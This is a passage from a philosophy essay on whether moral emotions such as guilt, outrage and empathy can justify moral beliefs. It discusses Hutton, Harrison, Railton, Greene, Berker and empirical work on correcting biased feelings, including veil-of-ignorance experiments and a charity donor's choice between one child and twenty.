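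Echeverri offers this account only for basic emotions such as fear and disgust, so it doesn't cover the guilt after the joke. A disposition the man has acquired over the years does make him feel guilty when he sees his friend's smile stiffen. But Echeverri thinks that guilt relies on moral and cultural assumptions, so its justification depends on the justification of other beliefs. If Echeverri is right, the man's guilt can be justified only if he also has reason to accept something like "one shouldn't make fun of a friend's divorce". The guilt could then draw his attention to a moral truth he had neglected, but his moral justification couldn't begin with the guilt.

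Cowan and Hutton disagree with this, and their view seems more plausible for the man at dinner, who felt guilty despite thinking that friends can joke about anything. Echeverri could reply that the man must have accepted the opposite without realising it. This dispute seems hard to settle, since a person who tacitly accepts a rule and a person who is merely disposed to feel guilty about breaking it may behave the same way. Echeverri also leaves open how a justified emotion justifies a judgement. He lists conditions that a justified basic emotion must meet, but doesn't claim they are enough, because some dispositions are bad. Timid people, for instance, often fear harmless things.

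### Hutton: seeing an act as wrong

Hutton (2024) argues that an emotion may change what a person perceives, and that this perception can then justify a moral belief. He illustrates how a mental state might change perception with a recording, made from a spoken sentence, that at first sounds like meaningless whistling. After people hear the original sentence, they hear words in the same recording.

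If guilt works in a similar way, the man might feel it while still at the table and then hear the laughter as cruel. This experience would justify him in believing that the joke was wrong, provided that the guilt was itself justified. Hutton argues that meeting this condition doesn't require further moral reasons. The man needs some non-moral information, such as the look on his friend's face, and to respond to it fittingly. He can learn to do this as he grows up, without first having justified moral beliefs.

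Cowan's objection to this kind of view is that if the guilt is justified, it already supports the belief, so the perception adds nothing. Hutton replies that guilt might need to be justified and still be unable to justify a belief by itself. Deonna and Teroni, for example, think that fear is a way of treating a dog as dangerous, not a representation of it as dangerous. If guilt is like this, it may not represent the joke as wrong, and the perception could supply that representation.

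Hutton calls the idea that emotions change perception in this way a promising hypothesis, and acknowledges that they may only change what people pay attention to. His account also fits the dinner table better than the journey home, when the man is remembering the joke rather than perceiving it. In *Moral Experience*, Hutton himself defends the simpler view that the emotion is the moral experience.

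The account explains the difference between the man and Katherine. His guilt is a response to something that really makes an act wrong, and her outrage isn't. But we can apply it only if we already know which features make acts wrong. Katherine could read Hutton's article, agree with all of it and conclude that her outrage is one of the justified emotions. Hutton shows how moral beliefs could be justified, but doesn't give people a way to tell whether their own beliefs are.

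### Harrison: reliability and learned competence

Harrison argues that reliability isn't enough to explain the difference, because an emotion can fail to justify a belief even when forming beliefs in that way usually leads to true ones. She imagines buying coffee every morning from a randomly chosen café. Some of the cafés sell very strong coffee, which makes her nervous about the day ahead. By coincidence, she nearly always has something to be nervous about on those days, such as a serious performance review. Her nervousness is reliable, but Harrison thinks it doesn't justify her in believing that the day ahead calls for it, since she feels it only because of the caffeine.

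The man's guilt could also be reliable by accident. Suppose he feels guilty whenever he has drunk three glasses of wine, and he makes cruel jokes only on those evenings. His guilt would nearly always follow a cruel joke, although the joke didn't cause it. His wife, who has noticed the pattern, could treat his guilt as excellent evidence that he had been cruel, since its likelihood ratio would be high. But he hasn't noticed it, and to him the guilt might as well be a random mood. So a feeling can be good evidence for someone who knows it is reliable without justifying the belief of the person who feels it.

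Harrison proposes that an emotion justifies a belief when it comes from a learned competence. A person learns emotionally, through repeated experience, that a certain kind of situation has a certain value, and later feels the emotion because of what she has learned. If the man has spent years among friends who tease each other, has sometimes gone too far and has seen the results, he may have learned to recognise a cruel joke by how he feels about it. His guilt after this joke would then justify his belief, unless the wine caused the guilt.

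Harrison thinks that these competences are narrow. The man may have learned when to feel guilty about jokes among old friends but not about how he treats his employees. This seems right, and it suggests more useful questions than whether people should trust their emotions in general. The man can ask how much experience he has had of situations like this one, and whether anything in it was new to him.

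However, Katherine may have learned her outrage through repeated experience too, perhaps from hearing relatives speak of gay people with contempt. Harrison can reply that she hasn't learned that the kiss is wrong, because it isn't, and nobody can learn something false. But then we again need to know what is wrong before we can tell who has the competence. To avoid this, we would have to look at how people acquired the feeling and whether their experience could have corrected it. The man's friends can correct him about which jokes hurt, through their expressions or by telling him afterwards. They can't correct him as easily about which jokes are wrong, because a fair remark can also hurt and a cruel one may amuse everybody at the table.

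## When learned moral feelings are reliable

If experience can train a person's moral feelings, how much she should trust them depends on what that experience was like. Peter Railton and Joshua Greene agree about most of the psychology, but Railton thinks people have often had the right kind of experience, while Greene thinks they often haven't and that they trust their moral feelings far too much.

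### The lawyer and the jury

Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, argues that affect is a flexible learning system rather than a set of quick, automatic reactions, and that it can pick up patterns a person can't put into words. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, retells Railton's invented example of a lawyer defending a man accused of murder. Her evidence is very strong, but she senses that she isn't reaching the jury. The feeling grows until she drops the detached, meticulous style she is known for, looks each juror in the eye and speaks with conviction. She wins the case.

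Her feeling came from long experience of juries and of people in general, and she thought about it before she acted on it. It wasn't a reflex, since her habit was to stay detached. She also learned something from the feeling that she couldn't have worked out from the strength of her evidence.

The lawyer is fictional, so her success proves nothing about real feelings. In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) draws on research with rats that have explored a maze. While such a rat rests, its brain activity traces routes it has taken and short cuts it has never taken. At a junction, the activity runs ahead along each path. The rat seems to have built a map, not just learned to feel good about turning left. If people's feelings also draw on models of how the world works, a feeling could be a good guide to a situation the person has never faced. But navigating a maze is very different from judging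 right and wrong.

To say that somebody has learned something implies that they got it right, so a theory of moral learning needs a standard for getting it right. Railton tries to base one on what rival moral theories have in common, so that people don't first have to agree on a list of moral truths. On his account, moral thinking is impartial, general and consistent, doesn't rest on anyone's special authority, guides what people do, and takes account of harm and benefit to everyone affected. By this standard, a man who stops telling jokes about immigrants once he sees how the jokes hurt his neighbour has probably learned something, whichever theory is true. The standard helps less with the footbridge case, where people on both sides can claim to be impartial and concerned about harm.

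### The nurse and the baby

Allman and Woodward (2008), in *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, defend a similar view using a case reported by the psychologist Gary Klein. An inexperienced nurse looking after a premature baby noticed that the baby was lethargic and that her temperature had dropped, but the temperature was still within the normal range and the nurse wasn't worried. A more experienced nurse thought the baby "just looked funny". She noticed the baby's mottled skin and rounded belly, and told the doctor that the baby was in serious trouble. The baby had an early-stage infection that would probably have killed her without immediate treatment.

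The inexperienced nurse had seen several of the signs without putting them together. Her colleague had learned to put them together by judging which babies were ill and then finding out from tests whether she was right. The colleague may not have been able to state any rule she was following.

Allman and Woodward think people can learn in much the same way to sense that an act is wrong. They argue that conscious reasoning can handle only a few considerations at a time, so someone who relies on it alone is likely to miss something important. Their main example is the abuse of prisoners by Americans at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, which included sexual humiliation, religious insults and threats with dogs. They argue that the people who authorised such methods thought about the information they might get, but failed to appreciate how degrading the prisoners would find the methods or how widely guards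 would use them once they were allowed. Revulsion might have made them consider both. However, this is easier to say in hindsight, and an official could have felt just as much revulsion at the thought of letting a bomber withhold information.

They also describe a woman whose frontal lobes had been damaged early in life. She watched a Holocaust survivor recall how he and two other boys had promised to stick together. When one of them began to limp, German soldiers shot him, and the other two were too frightened to protest. Most people think the survivor feels guilt or shame, but she listed pain, anger and sadness. She rated the boys' conduct as mildly acceptable because the choice was between three deaths and one. Many people might agree with her verdict, but she apparently gave no thought to the promise. This fits the idea that people without certain emotions take too little into account,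 though she is only one patient.

The comparison with the nurse has a gap, because a blood test can show whether a baby is ill but no comparable test shows whether an act was wrong. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* makes a related objection to Railton and to Allman and Woodward. Even if sophisticated learning produces our moral intuitions, philosophers can't use an intuition in an argument without giving some reason to trust it.

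### Greene's two conditions

Greene accepts that moral feelings can reflect a lot of learning. He used to suggest that people have an innate aversion to hands-on violence in particular, but he now thinks they mostly learn it. He describes his disagreement with Railton as one of emphasis.

Greene points out that a feeling can be flexible while a person is acquiring it and rigid when she uses it. Decades of experience may have shaped her horror of pushing a man off a bridge, but the horror doesn't go away when she hears that the push would save five lives. She can only decide not to act on it. Greene compares intuitions to a camera's automatic settings, which are quick and suit most pictures. He compares deliberate reasoning to its manual mode, which is slower and easier to get wrong but can handle unusual conditions.

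He argues that a learned feeling will be reliable only if the person's experience is representative of the cases she is now judging and the feedback she received matches the values she holds. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but not at ice fishing in Manitoba. She also needs a teacher who knows which fish are worth catching, which depends on whether she wants to eat them, sell them or just enjoy the struggle.

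Plenty of experience doesn't help if the feedback is bad. Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it can't taste. Every meal is pleasant, so the rat likes the food more and more until it dies.

Railton could reply that feelings based on a mental map would adapt better than Greene expects. Greene allows that some intuitions may draw on such models, but he doubts that people can easily revise a model they aren't conscious of. If the rules of English grammar changed overnight, newly correct sentences would still sound wrong, whereas a driver who hears that a party has moved can change her route at once.

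Railton himself says that intuitions will be poor if the experience behind them is poor, unrepresentative or biased, and he gives racism as an example. He mentions this as a limitation after a generally favourable account, while Greene thinks it should be the main point for anyone trying to settle a moral disagreement.

### Life within a group and disputes between groups

Greene expects feelings to work fairly well in everyday cooperation, where the usual temptation is to put oneself ahead of others. Children start learning early not to hit, steal, lie or break promises, and other people soon let them know when they do. Likewise, he thinks the lawyer's sense of the jury is reliable because she has spent her whole life dealing with people. He even accepts Railton's defence of the common reaction to Julie and Mark, because cultures have long experience of sex between siblings and evolution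 may also have shaped the reaction.

He expects feelings to do much worse in disputes between groups, such as those over abortion, capital punishment or how to distribute wealth. He says at least half of conflicting moral intuitions must be wrong, but nine out of ten people could be right and the tenth mistaken. His argument about feedback is better. A woman whose friends all doubt that the climate is changing will get approval for doubting it too, and an awkward silence if she doesn't. Among people who accept it, she would get the opposite reactions. Either way she learns which opinion is welcome, and more years of this would make her more confident but no more likely to be right.

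Greene also changes the story of the lawyer. In Railton's version, her client belongs to a disadvantaged minority, and she asks the jurors not to let race cloud their judgement. Greene imagines a prosecutor who is at least as good at reading jurors. He senses their prejudices, plays on them with subtle hints and gets an innocent man convicted. The lawyer's success therefore suggests that people can learn to sense what will persuade a jury, but not that they can learn to sense what is just.

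Railton's more encouraging example is same-sex marriage, on which many Americans changed their minds within a few years. He thinks they did so largely through feelings, as they discovered that relatives, friends and colleagues were gay. Greene finds this plausible but suspects the case is unusual, because gay people are often born into families hostile to them, whereas a racist white couple won't unexpectedly have a black child. If he is right, attitudes to gay people changed quickly because even people who would have avoided them found that they already knew some. Prejudiced people can usually keep away from those they dislike, and then, like the employee who stopped asking questions, they never find out they were wrong.

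### Feelings about unusual cases

Shoving somebody off a high place nearly always has terrible results in ordinary life. In the footbridge case, however, shoving one person to his death saves five others. Greene concludes that people's horror of shoving can't show whether this shove is wrong, because they learned it in situations where shoving does harm.

Suppose one shove in 10,000 does more good than harm. An aversion to all shoves would be right about the results in the other 9,999 cases. But if the aversion is equally strong in every case, feeling it doesn't help to distinguish a life-saving shove from a harmful one (its likelihood ratio is 1). The aversion is a good guide only because life-saving shoves are so rare, and that rarity doesn't support it in the footbridge case, where the shove saves lives by definition.

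People's judgements may depend on more than the shove. In another of Railton's cases, a terrorist with a bomb is about to board a bus, and a passenger can save himself and everyone else aboard by pushing an innocent person into the terrorist. The explosion kills both the terrorist and the person pushed. Most people in Railton's informal surveys approve of the push. Greene replies that they may feel the same aversion but find it easier to override in this setting. The survey answers alone can't show whether Railton or Greene is right.

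Some people may also not believe that the push would work. *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) discusses a study by Greene and others in which people who didn't accept that the push was certain to save the five were more likely to object to it. They may have been right to object to the case they had in mind, as with those who couldn't believe that Julie and Mark would come to no harm.

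Allman and Woodward distrust unusual cases for much the same reason as Greene. In a standard example, a captured terrorist will reveal where a bomb is only if he is tortured, and nobody will ever misuse torture afterwards. Allman and Woodward suggest that real torture is an unreliable way to get the truth and spreads to cases where almost nobody would defend it. A person's horror of torture may reflect these facts. If she feels the same about the imaginary case, she may be reacting to real torture, and if she feels differently, she has no experience of such cases to support her new reaction.

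They would rather consult people who know about real torture, such as John McCain. This seems sensible, but while a victim knows how bad torture is, he may know no more than anyone else about how often it makes prisoners tell the truth.

Greene concludes, more controversially, that consequentialism can't get a fair hearing if people test it by their feelings about worlds very unlike ours. Consequentialists think that the rightness of an act depends only on its results. The most familiar objections to their view use cases in which a normally dreadful act has the best results, such as a society where slavery makes people happier overall. Greene asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half their life to own one for the other half. If nobody would, a world in which slavery increased happiness would be very different from the one that gave us our horror of slavery.

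This argument assumes that an aversion to an act is a sign of the act's results. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to use a man's body as a tool can deny that the footbridge case is misleading. The push has unusual results, but it uses the man just as it would in real life. If her aversion is a response to using people this way, she learned it from cases that resemble this one in the relevant way.

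### The earlier argument against moral intuitions

Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer had earlier attacked the same intuition more directly. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, argues that for most of human evolution people could attack each other only at close range, by hitting, strangling or using a stick or stone. They developed strong emotional responses to this kind of violence. Nobody could kill with a railway switch until about two centuries ago, so pulling one doesn't arouse the same response. Roughly, the argument is:

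1. People think it is wrong to push the man because they respond emotionally to harming someone in a close, personal way.
2. Whether a person causes a harm close up or from a distance makes no moral difference.
3. So people are responding to something morally irrelevant.
4. So they shouldn't trust this intuition, or others like it that count against doing what has the best results.

The evidence for the first premise came largely from brain scans. Greene and his colleagues scanned nine people in one experiment, another nine in a second and 32 in a later study. Each person considered about 60 situations. Some involved "personal" harm like the push, some involved other moral problems, and some had nothing to do with morality, such as how to harvest more turnips. The personal cases produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, while the impersonal ones produced more in areas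 associated with reasoning.

Singer also relied on how long people took to answer. Those who approved of a personal harm took 6.8 seconds on average, and those who rejected it took 5.0. He thought the slower group had felt the same aversion and reasoned their way past it. But Berker explains that the personal cases included some that hardly anyone would find difficult, such as pushing an unpleasant boss off a building to be rid of him. Nearly everyone rejected these quickly, which lowered the average time for rejections. When Greene's group left such cases out, they found no reliable difference in response times.

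The scans have problems too. One area associated with emotion was more active when people *approved* of personal harms. The researchers' definition of a personal harm also didn't pick out the acts that people reject. In an example by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a turntable in the path of a trolley. A bystander can push the turntable to move them out of the way, but the turntable will crush someone else. This counts as a personal harm under the definition, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. Greene later conceded that the definition doesn't work.

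### Berker's objection

Berker's main objection would stand even if the scans were perfect. The second premise, that closeness makes no moral difference, is a moral judgement, and no scan could support it. Greene and Singer both admit this. But once we accept that premise, it no longer matters whether the response is emotional. A judgement against the push would be just as suspect if people reached it by a calm calculation that gave weight to closeness. The premise would give no reason to distrust people whose powerful emotion made them reject the push because it uses a man as a tool.

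Berker objects to the argument that the neuroscience matters because emotions are unreliable in general or work by crude rules of thumb. He says we can identify a crude rule in arithmetic because we know the right answers, but people disagree about the right answers to moral questions. He doesn't think it helps to say that evolution produced the intuition either, because evolution also underlies people's ability to do mathematics and science.

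The second premise also becomes less plausible as psychologists describe the response more accurately. In the later study that Berker discusses, Greene and others concluded that people object most when someone intentionally harms another person using his own muscular force. Many people think that intentions matter morally, though hardly anyone thinks that muscular force does.

Berker allows neuroscience an indirect role. If a brain area known to help people recognise intentions is active during a moral judgement, researchers have a clue about what the judgement depends on. They would still have to decide whether intentions matter morally.

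Königs (2018) notes that Greene has since changed his argument several times. The version about unrepresentative experience makes psychology more relevant, because where a feeling came from affects how far anyone should trust it in a new setting. This improves on the claim about closeness, but it still needs the moral premise that what matters about the push is its results. Berker could say that the argument again depends mainly on this premise.

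### Whether the principles survive

The principle that five deaths are worse than one also seems to be an intuition. If coming from evolution and upbringing discredits moral intuitions in general, it may discredit this one as well as the aversion to pushing the man, and leave nothing to replace that aversion.

Singer raises this objection himself and answers that natural selection favours concern for relatives and for people who return favours, but not for strangers merely because they are human. He therefore doubts that natural selection produced the idea that everyone's death matters equally. He suggests that this idea may be a rational intuition, like the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that one person's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe. He admits that it is hard to say what makes a moral judgement rational, but thinks the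 only alternative is moral scepticism.

Berker finds it hard to believe that evolution had no part in these intuitions, even indirectly. Even if Singer is right about their origin, an intuition that evolution didn't produce can still be false. Berker adds that opponents can accuse consequentialists of ignoring things that matter, for instance by treating people as mere containers of well-being.

Greene replies that basic consequentialist principles attach value to a goal, such as happiness, and not to a type of act, so they can't go wrong the way a habit of avoiding shoves does when a shove would save lives. This answers one worry, but it isn't clear that the principles meet his own conditions any better. Nobody learned that strangers' happiness counts equally by assuming it and then finding it to be true. If a lack of feedback is a reason for distrust, it counts against this principle too.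 If people can accept the principle because it seems right on reflection, others can accept a principle against using people as tools for the same reason. Greene's conditions are more useful for comparing feelings about particular kinds of situation than for choosing between such principles.

### Four feelings compared

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions to check before trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to predict, and the person must have had a chance to learn its regularities. Kahneman and Klein agree on these conditions although Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgement and Klein studied skilled judgement. A regular environment can still be uncertain. In poker, for example, some ways of playing are reliably better than others, even though good players lose many hands.

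These conditions are enough for a nurse or a poker player, who knows what counts as success. Moral feelings should also meet Greene's condition that the feedback matches the person's values. The entries below are judgements about typical cases, not measurements.

| Feeling | Is there a regular pattern to learn? | Does the person find out how things went? | What does the feedback reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
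| A nurse's worry about a patient | Yes, many illnesses have typical signs | Usually, and soon | Being right about who is ill |
| Guilt at betraying a friend | Mostly, since people tend to resent betrayal | Often, unless the friend never hears of it | Keeping friends' trust |
| Anger at a rival group | Partly, but its members differ | Seldom at first hand | Loyalty to one's own side |
| Unease about a policy's effects in a century | Partly for physical effects, much less for societies | Never | Pleasing people alive now |

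The nurse is in the best position because she finds out about both kinds of mistake. Tests show when she worried about a healthy baby, and a baby she wrongly thought was healthy gets visibly worse. But her worry is evidence about illness. If the doctors are deciding whether to continue a painful treatment that will probably fail, she can't use her skill at spotting infections to work out what they owe the baby.

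A man who feels guilty for passing on a friend's secret has probably seen since childhood how people react when someone does this, so his guilt is good evidence that his friend would be hurt. It is also some evidence that he did wrong, if he thinks friends' trust is worth keeping and the people whose reactions taught him were mostly right to be resentful. But suppose he belongs to a gang and feels guilty for telling the police that a friend had beaten up a shopkeeper. He learned that guilt from people who value loyalty to each other and care little about shopkeepers, so it may accurately predict his friend's reaction and still be a poor guide to whether he should have spoken.

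Anger at a rival group is harder to trust. Suppose a farmer is furious with the village upstream for taking too much water. He rarely talks to anyone from there, and hears about them from neighbours who share his anger and like him better for expressing it. The villagers may really be taking more than their share, but if he would be just as angry in a year when they weren't, his anger is no evidence that they are. It would be better evidence if it changed with the level of the river.

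An official who feels uneasy about a plan to bury toxic waste won't live to see the result a century later, but she may still have relevant experience. If she has inspected many old storage sites and seen the seals fail after twenty years, her unease about the seals deserves attention. She has no comparable experience of whether people in a hundred years will remember where the waste is or know how to deal with it, so feeling calm about that is no better evidence than feeling uneasy. The people she might harm can't complain to her, but those who would have to pay for a safer site can complain at the next meeting.

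## Correcting a feeling before relying on it

Suppose a charity sends a woman the story of Leila, a seven-year-old with a bone infection. The pain keeps her awake, and she hasn't been to school for a year. A gift of $2,000 would pay for her treatment. The same sum would treat twenty unnamed children with the same illness at a clinic in another country. The woman can afford only one of these gifts, and she badly wants to help Leila.

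If she suspects this feeling is biased, she could ignore it and decide some other way. She could leave the feeling as it is and adjust her judgement, as a driver subtracts 5 if he knows his speedometer reads 5 mph too high. Or she could try to change the feeling, by calming down about Leila or coming to care more about the other children.

### Hume, Smith and Bloom

Hume saw that people sympathise most with those who are close or similar to them, yet can still approve of the virtues of a distant stranger or even an enemy. They also think just as well of a generous man when he is in prison and can't help anyone. So people must be correcting their sympathies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume thought they do this because they would otherwise keep contradicting each other. Someone who calls a man "vicious" expects his listeners to agree, and they won't if he is only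 reporting a private grudge. So he has to set aside his mood, his interests and his relationship to the man, and take up the common point of view by looking at how the man's character affects the people around him.

In *Emotions, reflection and moral agency*, Mackenzie (2010) notes that Hume compared correcting a feeling with correcting the senses. A cow across a valley keeps looking smaller than a nearby dog, but nobody concludes that it is smaller. In the same way, a mother may keep feeling more for her son than for the boy he hit, and still judge that her son was in the wrong.

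Smith's method works more on the feeling itself. People want others to sympathise with them, so they try to bring their emotions to a level that an informed and impartial spectator could share. The farmer who is furious with the village upstream could ask how angry a traveller would be if he knew the level of the river and owned no land on it. Kauppinen interprets this as a way of regulating emotion by shifting attention and reinterpreting what has happened. But the farmer invents the traveller and may give him the farmer's own opinions, so a real outsider would be a better check.

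Neither method does much to correct the donor's feeling. She isn't related to any of the children and has nothing to gain from choosing Leila, so she is already fairly impartial in Hume's sense. An impartial spectator who had read the same letter might be just as moved by Leila. Her feeling is lopsided because of what the charity told her, and she has to correct for that.

Bloom advises ignoring emotional empathy and relying on compassion and reasoning. Peterson (2017), in *Is My Feeling Your Pain Bad for Others?*, replies that this makes sense only if empathy is a fixed trait. If people can train it, they should improve it instead of ignoring it. He cites an estimate that empathy is 68% heritable, but points out that a partly inherited trait can still change with learning. He is probably right about that, but training takes time, so it doesn't help the donor who has to answer a letter now.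 The problem with Bloom's plan is that compassion has much the same biases as empathy, as Persson and Savulescu also point out, so reasoning would have to do all the correcting.

### Comparing options side by side

Some facts are hard to judge without a comparison. In one experiment, one group said how much they would pay for a dictionary in good condition, and another group said how much they would pay for a dictionary with more entries but a damaged cover. The first group offered more. People who saw both dictionaries offered more for the one with more entries. Without a comparison, people couldn't easily tell whether the number of entries was good, but they could recognize a damaged cover as a flaw.

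The number of people in a charity appeal may work in the same way. *Victim Number Effects in Charitable Giving* (Garinther, Arrow and Razavi, 2021) reports three online experiments in which 1,348 people responded to several appeals for groups of different sizes, up to twelve people. Participants gave more to larger groups, whether the appeals came in order of size or at random, and they still did so when the researchers added an appeal for a single person. But when people in an earlier replication saw only one appeal, they offered no more for eight sick children than for one.

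This shows only that donations rose with the number of people helped, not that they rose in proportion. Someone who gave $1 to help one person and $2 to help twelve would fit the pattern. Participants who saw several appeals in a row that differed mainly in the number of people may also have guessed what the researchers were studying.

Comparison can also cause mistakes. Caserotti, Rubaltelli and Slovic (2019), in *How decision context changes the balance between cost and benefit*, found that when people saw two appeals together, the cause they ranked as more important seemed more beneficial than when they saw it alone. It also seemed less costly, whatever the actual costs. So a donor who compares charities should look up what each one costs rather than rely on her impression.

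### Reasoning from behind a veil of ignorance

In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls proposed that a just society is one that selfish people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in it. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) applied this "veil of ignorance" to particular moral decisions in seven experiments with 6,261 people. In the footbridge case, for example, participants imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people involved. They would have a five in six chance of surviving if the man was pushed, compared with one in six if he wasn't. They said what they would selfishly want, and then judged the ordinary version of the case. They approved of the push more often than people who hadn't done the exercise.

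Another experiment was closer to the donor's choice. Participants chose whether a $200 gift would cure two people in India of blindness or one person in the United States. Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) explains that some participants first imagined having a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians and a one-in-three chance of being the American. They were more likely than the others to choose the Indian charity. The choice involved real money because the researchers had promised to carry out one participant's decision. In Suttie (2019), *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions*, Greene says that the exercise doesn't require any warm feeling for humanity. It could therefore help someone whose sympathies don't change.

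The exercise also seems to counteract self-interest. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked Americans whether a doctor could give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old instead of a 65-year-old who had arrived first (*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, 2021). Whoever got it would live to 80. Someone with an equal chance of being either patient would gain an average of 27.5 years of life if the doctor saved the younger one, and 7.5 if the doctor saved the older one. Older participants tended to oppose favouring the young, but the exercise reversed this. The first study had 414 participants, and the team found the effect again with 1,276.

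The veil-of-ignorance exercise makes people do arithmetic as well as think impartially. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers used a case in 2019 in which a driverless car can save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. The comparison group did the same exercise with the odds reversed, imagining a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. They were less willing to approve of the sacrifice than people who imagined an equal chance of being anyone. But imagining that they were probably the passenger may have turned them against the sacrifice, which would exaggerate the effect of the veil. Experiments in which the comparison group did no exercise avoid this problem.

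Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, object that the instructions told people to answer selfishly, and that the option that saved more lives was also safer for them. Martin and colleagues instead gave people an even chance of being the passenger or a pedestrian, so that neither option was safer. People still favoured the car that saved more lives and were more willing to buy one, which selfishness can't easily explain.

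Choosing behind a veil of ignorance can lead people to favour the worst off over the greatest total benefit. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) describes five studies in which people had good or bad positions in a harvesting task and chose a rule for an AI helper. Those who didn't know their position were more likely to choose a rule that helped whoever was worst off over one that produced the biggest total harvest. The researchers later assigned new positions, which gave some people a selfish reason to switch rules. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* reports that those who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their rule in three of the studies, with odds ratios of 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3, but that a fourth study found no such difference.

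So the veil removes the bias of knowing who one is, but people's choices behind it may still depend on how they feel about risk. The veil also leaves out some moral objections. A person might selfishly want five chances in six of surviving and still think it wrong to use a man's body to stop a trolley. The shift in the donation experiment is easier to count as an improvement, because both gifts do the same kind of good and neither requires harming anyone.

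A general prompt to think harder seems to have less effect. In a 2012 study by Joseph Paxton and others, people gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas just after working on puzzles with tempting wrong answers, but both replications listed in FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* failed.

### Trying to change the feeling

Reappraisal means thinking about a situation in a way that makes it less upsetting. A medical student who feels faint during an operation might tell herself that the cut will make the patient better. In *Liberating Reason From the Passions* (2012), Matthew Feinberg and colleagues tested how reappraisal affects moral judgement, using dilemmas designed to arouse disgust. In the first two of three studies, people who reappraised more made fewer intuitive judgements, and in the second they also spent longer deliberating. In the third, the researchers told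 some participants to reappraise their reactions to an upsetting film. These participants then reacted less strongly to the dilemmas than people who had only watched the film, and weaker reactions were associated with fewer intuitive judgements.

The title implies that the passions were interfering with reason. The studies show that people relied less on their first reaction, which is an improvement only if that reaction was a poor guide. It may have been, since the evidence that disgust is a reliable sign of wrongdoing is weak. But reappraisal could weaken a reliable feeling just as effectively.

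The donor might also try to raise her concern for the twenty children by imagining what they feel. Many experiments seem to show that this works. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) combined 177 comparisons from 85 papers in which people learned about someone in distress and rated how compassionate or sympathetic they felt. Most of the experiments compared people told to imagine the person's feelings with people told to stay objective and detached. Some also included people given no instructions, and their ratings change how the results should be interpreted.

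| More concerned group | Less concerned group | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined the other's feelings | Stayed detached | 0.68 |
| Imagined being in the other's place | Stayed detached | 0.56 |
| No instructions | Stayed detached | 0.45 |
| Imagined the other's feelings | No instructions | 0.08 (not significant) |

If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who imagined the other's feelings felt more concern than only about 53% of those with no instructions. The average person with no instructions felt more than about 67% of those who tried to stay detached. So the instruction to imagine seems to add very little concern, and most of the apparent benefit comes from the comparison group trying to stay detached. The top figure is also probably too high. Of the 107 results behind it, 84% were statistically significant, which is more than expected from studies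 of that size, and different corrections for bias give estimates of the true difference from 0.05 to 0.68.

The Sheri Summers experiment compared people who imagined the feelings of a dying girl on a waiting list with people who tried to stay objective. Many people would probably have pitied her without any instruction, so the effort to stay objective may have produced much of the difference between the groups. If so, the experiment is better evidence that detachment reduces favouritism than that imagining her feelings increases it.

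People in these experiments usually read or heard about one person in obvious need, so they may already have felt nearly as much concern as they could. But McAuliffe and colleagues found no good evidence that imagining someone's feelings raises concern more when that person is someone participants would normally ignore. In one analysis, trying to imagine an outsider's feelings seemed to reduce concern, though the researchers suspect this was due to chance.

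Longer training may succeed where a single instruction fails. McAuliffe and colleagues cite two research groups, led by Susanne Leiberg and Helen Weng, which found that compassion training, in which people deliberately practise concern for others, increased help for people in distress more than other kinds of training did. Neither group had selected unusually unsympathetic participants, so the results suggest that ordinary people can learn to care more. They don't show that people learn to care in proportion to need, which the donor fails to do.

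Changing the description of a group is easier than changing the donor, but it may not change how much people give. In Garinther (2021), *Framing Effects in Persuasive Messaging*, people felt more sympathy for "15 individuals who work for a small accounting company" than for a company made up of 15 people. Describing refugees in the same two ways made no difference to how much people wanted to help or how much they gave.

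### Leila and the twenty

The donor can get the right answer without changing how she feels. Leila's story has probably given her a better idea of what the illness is like than a medical description would, especially as people tend to underestimate pain they aren't feeling. But her distress is about one child, so it would be the same whether the clinic could treat two children for $2,000 or two hundred.

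Persson and Savulescu suggest imagining the suffering of one arbitrary member of a group, then reminding oneself that each of the others suffers just as much. The donor can start by supposing that one of the twenty is exactly like Leila. She now has as much reason to help that child as to help Leila. Her feeling has told her how bad the child's illness is, but it leaves out the other nineteen, and she has to add them by counting:

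expected benefit = number of children × how bad each case is × chance of a cure

If she scores Leila's illness as 1 and both treatments work 90% of the time, the expected benefit is 0.9 for Leila and 18 for the twenty. The result doesn't depend on exact figures. If the other children are only half as ill on average and the clinic cures only half of them, their expected benefit is 20 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5, which is still more than five times Leila's 0.9.

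She should check how typical Leila is, because a charity may choose its most heartbreaking case for a letter. She should also ask whether she has a duty to Leila that doesn't depend on the numbers, as she might if Leila were her niece or if she had already promised to pay for Leila's treatment. The multiplication also assumes that benefits to different people add up. A few philosophers deny this, and neither her distress nor her arithmetic can settle the question.

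The donor doesn't have to feel twenty times as sad before she pays the clinic. She may still wish she were helping Leila, just as the distant cow still looks small.

### When correction does harm

The woman with the cruel message could use any of these methods to talk herself into sending it. She could reappraise her dread as squeamishness. She could tell herself that an impartial spectator would admire her honesty, and that in her friend's place she would want to know the truth. Haidt compares reasoning to a lawyer working for a client, but here it would be defending her irritation. The message would still humiliate her friend, and she would no longer have her dread as a warning.

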